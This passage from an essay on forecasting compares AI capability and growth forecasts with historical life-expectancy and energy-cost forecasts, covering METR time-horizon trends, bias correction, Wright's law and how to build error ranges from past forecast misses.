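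The trends in AI capability and economic growth could both continue. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed seem to expect this. On average they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, while the median economist expected growth of only 2.5%. But both trends can continue only if each further doubling of capability keeps having little effect on the economy. Extending either trend does not support that assumption, because it concerns how the two are linked.

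A simple example shows why past growth is weak evidence about the link. Suppose AI now adds 0.1 percentage points to growth that would otherwise be 2%, and that its contribution doubles every year:

g(t) = 2 + 0.1 × 2^t

Growth is 2.2% after one year, 2.4% after two, 2.8% after three and 5.2% after five. The first two figures would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Steady growth so far is therefore consistent with an AI effect that will stay small or one that is growing fast from a low base.

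Other arithmetic supports the slow trend, because economic growth can slow for the reason Wilmoth gave for total mortality, that the fast-changing part becomes a smaller share of the total. When a technology makes some goods very cheap, people spend more of their income on things it has not improved, such as care or housing, and slower productivity growth in those sectors lowers the average. A study that Karger and colleagues cite allows for this and finds that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The size of this effect depends on how much work AI still can't do, which we can't learn from mortality records.

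The slow trend also depends on the period used to measure it. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, but over thousands of years its growth has mostly accelerated. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky cites a projection of that longer record in which growth exceeds 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065. He mentions good reasons not to rely on it, and he cites another report that finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

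The longevity record has precedents for both sides. The best-practice line for women held for 160 years through many changes in medicine, which favours extending the slow trend regardless of laboratory results. But the yearly gains of Swedish men more than tripled around 1980, so a forecaster who had extended their earlier, slower trend would have been badly wrong.

The slow trend is the better starting point for forecasting AI's effects over the next five years or so, because drug trials, factories and government agencies take years to change. This reason gets weaker the further ahead the forecast goes.

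### Correcting for past bias

If experts have usually been too cautious, one might simply add something to their forecasts. Britain around 2010 shows the danger. The ONS's projections for 20 years ahead had been too low by an average of 2.5 years for men and 1.5 for women. In proportion, that is a shortfall of about 1.5 and 0.9 years at 12 years ahead. Suppose the ONS had added these amounts to its 2012-based projections for 2024:

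| | Outcome in 2024 | Projection | Error | Corrected projection | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 79.4 | 82.0 | +2.6 | 83.5 | +4.1 |
| Women | 83.3 | 85.4 | +2.1 | 86.3 | +3.0 |

The correction would have increased the men's error by more than half. But the same method applied to the 1987-based projections would have cut the men's error for 2001 from 2.0 years to about a quarter of a year.

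This kind of correction works until the trend turns, when the evidence for it looks strongest because the record of shortfalls is longest. The British forecasters had already made a milder version of it by raising their assumptions after 2002. Keilman's guess of about 97 for Norwegian men in 2050 failed for a similar reason, since he extended a run of upward revisions.

For AI forecasts, even the direction of the correction is unclear. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were too cautious about AI on every question scored so far, which suggests bringing expert dates forward. But the AI Futures Project found its own scenario too fast and calculated that, at 65% of the pace, its transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Each correction is based on evidence about particular forecasters and cannot be applied to forecasters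 in general. Cotra had already raised her median forecast from just under 20 hours to 24 because progress might have sped up, but seven weeks later she thought even 24 was too low.

### How the records differ

Life expectancy is calculated in much the same way for 1840 as for 2000, and a year of life is the same length in both. METR's time horizon goes back only to 2019, and in 2026 METR changed the test by adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a constant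 doubling time need not mean constant progress.

The trend is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, including failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

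Harder tasks will not remove these problems soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so a trend in checkable tasks probably overstates progress in work that needs judgement.

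AI forecasters do have one large advantage in getting quick feedback on capabilities. Lundström could not tell in 2000 whether a slowdown among Swedish women would last, and finding out took years. Someone who forecasts next year's benchmark scores can check the result and adjust many times in the span of one 20-year mortality forecast. But forecasts of growth or life expectancy in 2050 take as long to check as the demographers' forecasts did. The tournament's next batch of questions will not have answers until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

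The forecasters' incentives differ too. The American actuaries valued consistency from one year to the next, and nobody offered them money for a bold forecast, whereas leaders of AI companies can attract investors with one. Academics may feel pressure in the other direction. Ajay Gambhir, who studies the cost of energy technology, told Quartz that "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast that a cost will fall by 80%, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that much. How to adjust an AI forecast for incentives therefore depends on who made it.

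### Energy technology and the choice of comparison

Longevity may be a misleading comparison because someone who thinks experts underrate AI will naturally remember a field where pessimists were wrong, and forecasts of a limit to human life are among the most famous such failures. The longevity record is more mixed than its reputation, since optimists were wrong after 2010, but a single field still can't show how experts usually err.

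Energy technology is a useful second case because researchers have compared experts with simple trend models there. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected experts' past forecasts of what six technologies would cost in 2019. They then worked out what simple models would have forecast from the data available at the time. Some models assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, a generalisation of Moore's law. Others use Wright's law, which ties the cost C to the total amount ever produced, X:

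C = C₁ × X^(−b)

With b = 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. If production grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same forecast.

CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell. The models' medians were closer than the experts' to the actual 2019 cost for five of the six, and the models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges were much more likely to contain it. But the forecast medians were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, so the simple models were too cautious as well, much as the Lee–Carter model was about life expectancy.

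The comparison covers few technologies, at most ten years and a single period, during which government policies lowered the costs of several of them at the same time. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers therefore do not conclude that models beat experts in most cases. Some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome.

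Beiter, Wiser and colleagues found the same bias in a separate survey on wind power, *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*. The costs experts forecast in 2020 were half those they had forecast in 2015. This resembles the Norwegian mortality office's repeated upward revisions, and in both cases the next revision may not go the same way.

Some energy forecasts were also too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups also underestimated the price of green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity.

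Two of the six technologies in Meng and colleagues' study were electrolysis cells, which split water to make hydrogen. Cost forecasts were too high for five of the six, so at least one kind of cell became cheaper than forecasters expected. Yet hydrogen itself later turned out more expensive than expected. The two results come from different forecasters and years, but the likely explanation is that hydrogen's price also depends on electricity, construction and borrowing. A forecaster can be too pessimistic about a component and too optimistic about the product that depends on it, and someone forecasting AI's effects from its capabilities could make the same mistake.

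Karnofsky reports that expectations of human-level AI were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, and that for years afterwards few experts saw it as a medium-term prospect. He thinks people often exaggerate how extreme the early forecasts were.

A fairer test would sample many fields regardless of who lost. The closest is a database of costs and production for 62 technologies, which Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* to compare six forecasting laws. Wright's law did best. Even this sample probably favours successful technologies, since those that fail early seldom leave long cost records. Overall, the evidence suggests that simple trends are hard to beat when a technology is already improving steadily and being measured, but that optimists often lose when it is barely in use.

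### What a forecaster can do

AI forecasters can back-test their methods as Nagy and colleagues did, giving each method only the data available at some past date. A single start date can make a method look better than it is, as 1987 would have done for the bias correction in British projections, so a forecaster should repeat the test from several. For METR's time horizon, that means forecasting 2025 and 2026 four times, using the data up to 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn. A method designed after seeing the data, as Lee–Carter was, will probably do worse in future than in the test.

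Forecasts should also report results from more than one base period. *From Sputnik to Starship* does this for the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit, which it projects will fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. Those figures assume that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average since 2010. The study repeats the calculation with averages over the past 30 and 10 years. Because it states the growth it assumes, readers can also question whether that growth will last. AI forecasters should do the same for computing power, because extrapolating a trend over time assumes that companies will keep increasing computing power as fast as before. The AI Futures Project expects that increase to slow.

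Forecasters should base their ranges on past forecast errors. Individual technologies often have only 15 or 20 years of data, so *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) pools errors across many technologies to set a range for each. AI forecasters could do the same across benchmarks.

The European mortality forecasts show how to build such a range. Their forecasts for 20 years ahead were too low by an average of 3.2 to 3.4 years, so 3.3 is a fair figure for the typical miss. Keilman and Pham found that errors in these forecasts roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In a normal distribution centred on zero, the average miss is 0.80 times the standard deviation, and 80% of errors fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The steps are:

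1. The standard deviation is 3.3 / 0.80, or about 4.1 years.
2. An 80% range extends 1.28 × 4.1, or about 5.3 years, on each side of the forecast.
3. The ONS's principal projection implies a life expectancy of about 81.8 for British men in 2044, so the range is 76.5 to 87.1.

The ONS's high and low variants will be only about 1.4 years apart by then under the Gompertz rule, so a pension scheme that used them as limits would be taking far more risk than it realised.

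The errors are deliberately centred on zero. Nearly all the European errors were on the same side, so a forecaster could have moved the whole range up by 3.3 years, but the British example shows that this makes the forecast worse if the trend has just turned. A wide range around an unadjusted forecast allows for both possibilities, though the outcome can still fall outside it. At 12 years ahead, the same method gives a range of about 2.5 years on each side. Around the 2012-based projection of 82.0 for men in 2024, that is 79.5 to 84.5, and the outcome was 79.4.

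Finally, forecasters should give separate figures for capabilities and effects. If rapid AI progress has probability p and would add d percentage points to growth, the expected addition is p × d. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed put p at about 0.14 and d at about 1, which gives 0.14 points. Someone who accepts their d but puts p at 0.5 gets 0.5 points, and someone who accepts their p but puts d at 5 gets 0.7. These two people expect similar growth for different reasons, and a single growth forecast would not show where they disagree or which of them was wrong. By 2030 everyone will know whether AI progress was rapid, but its effect on growth may not be visible until the 2040s.
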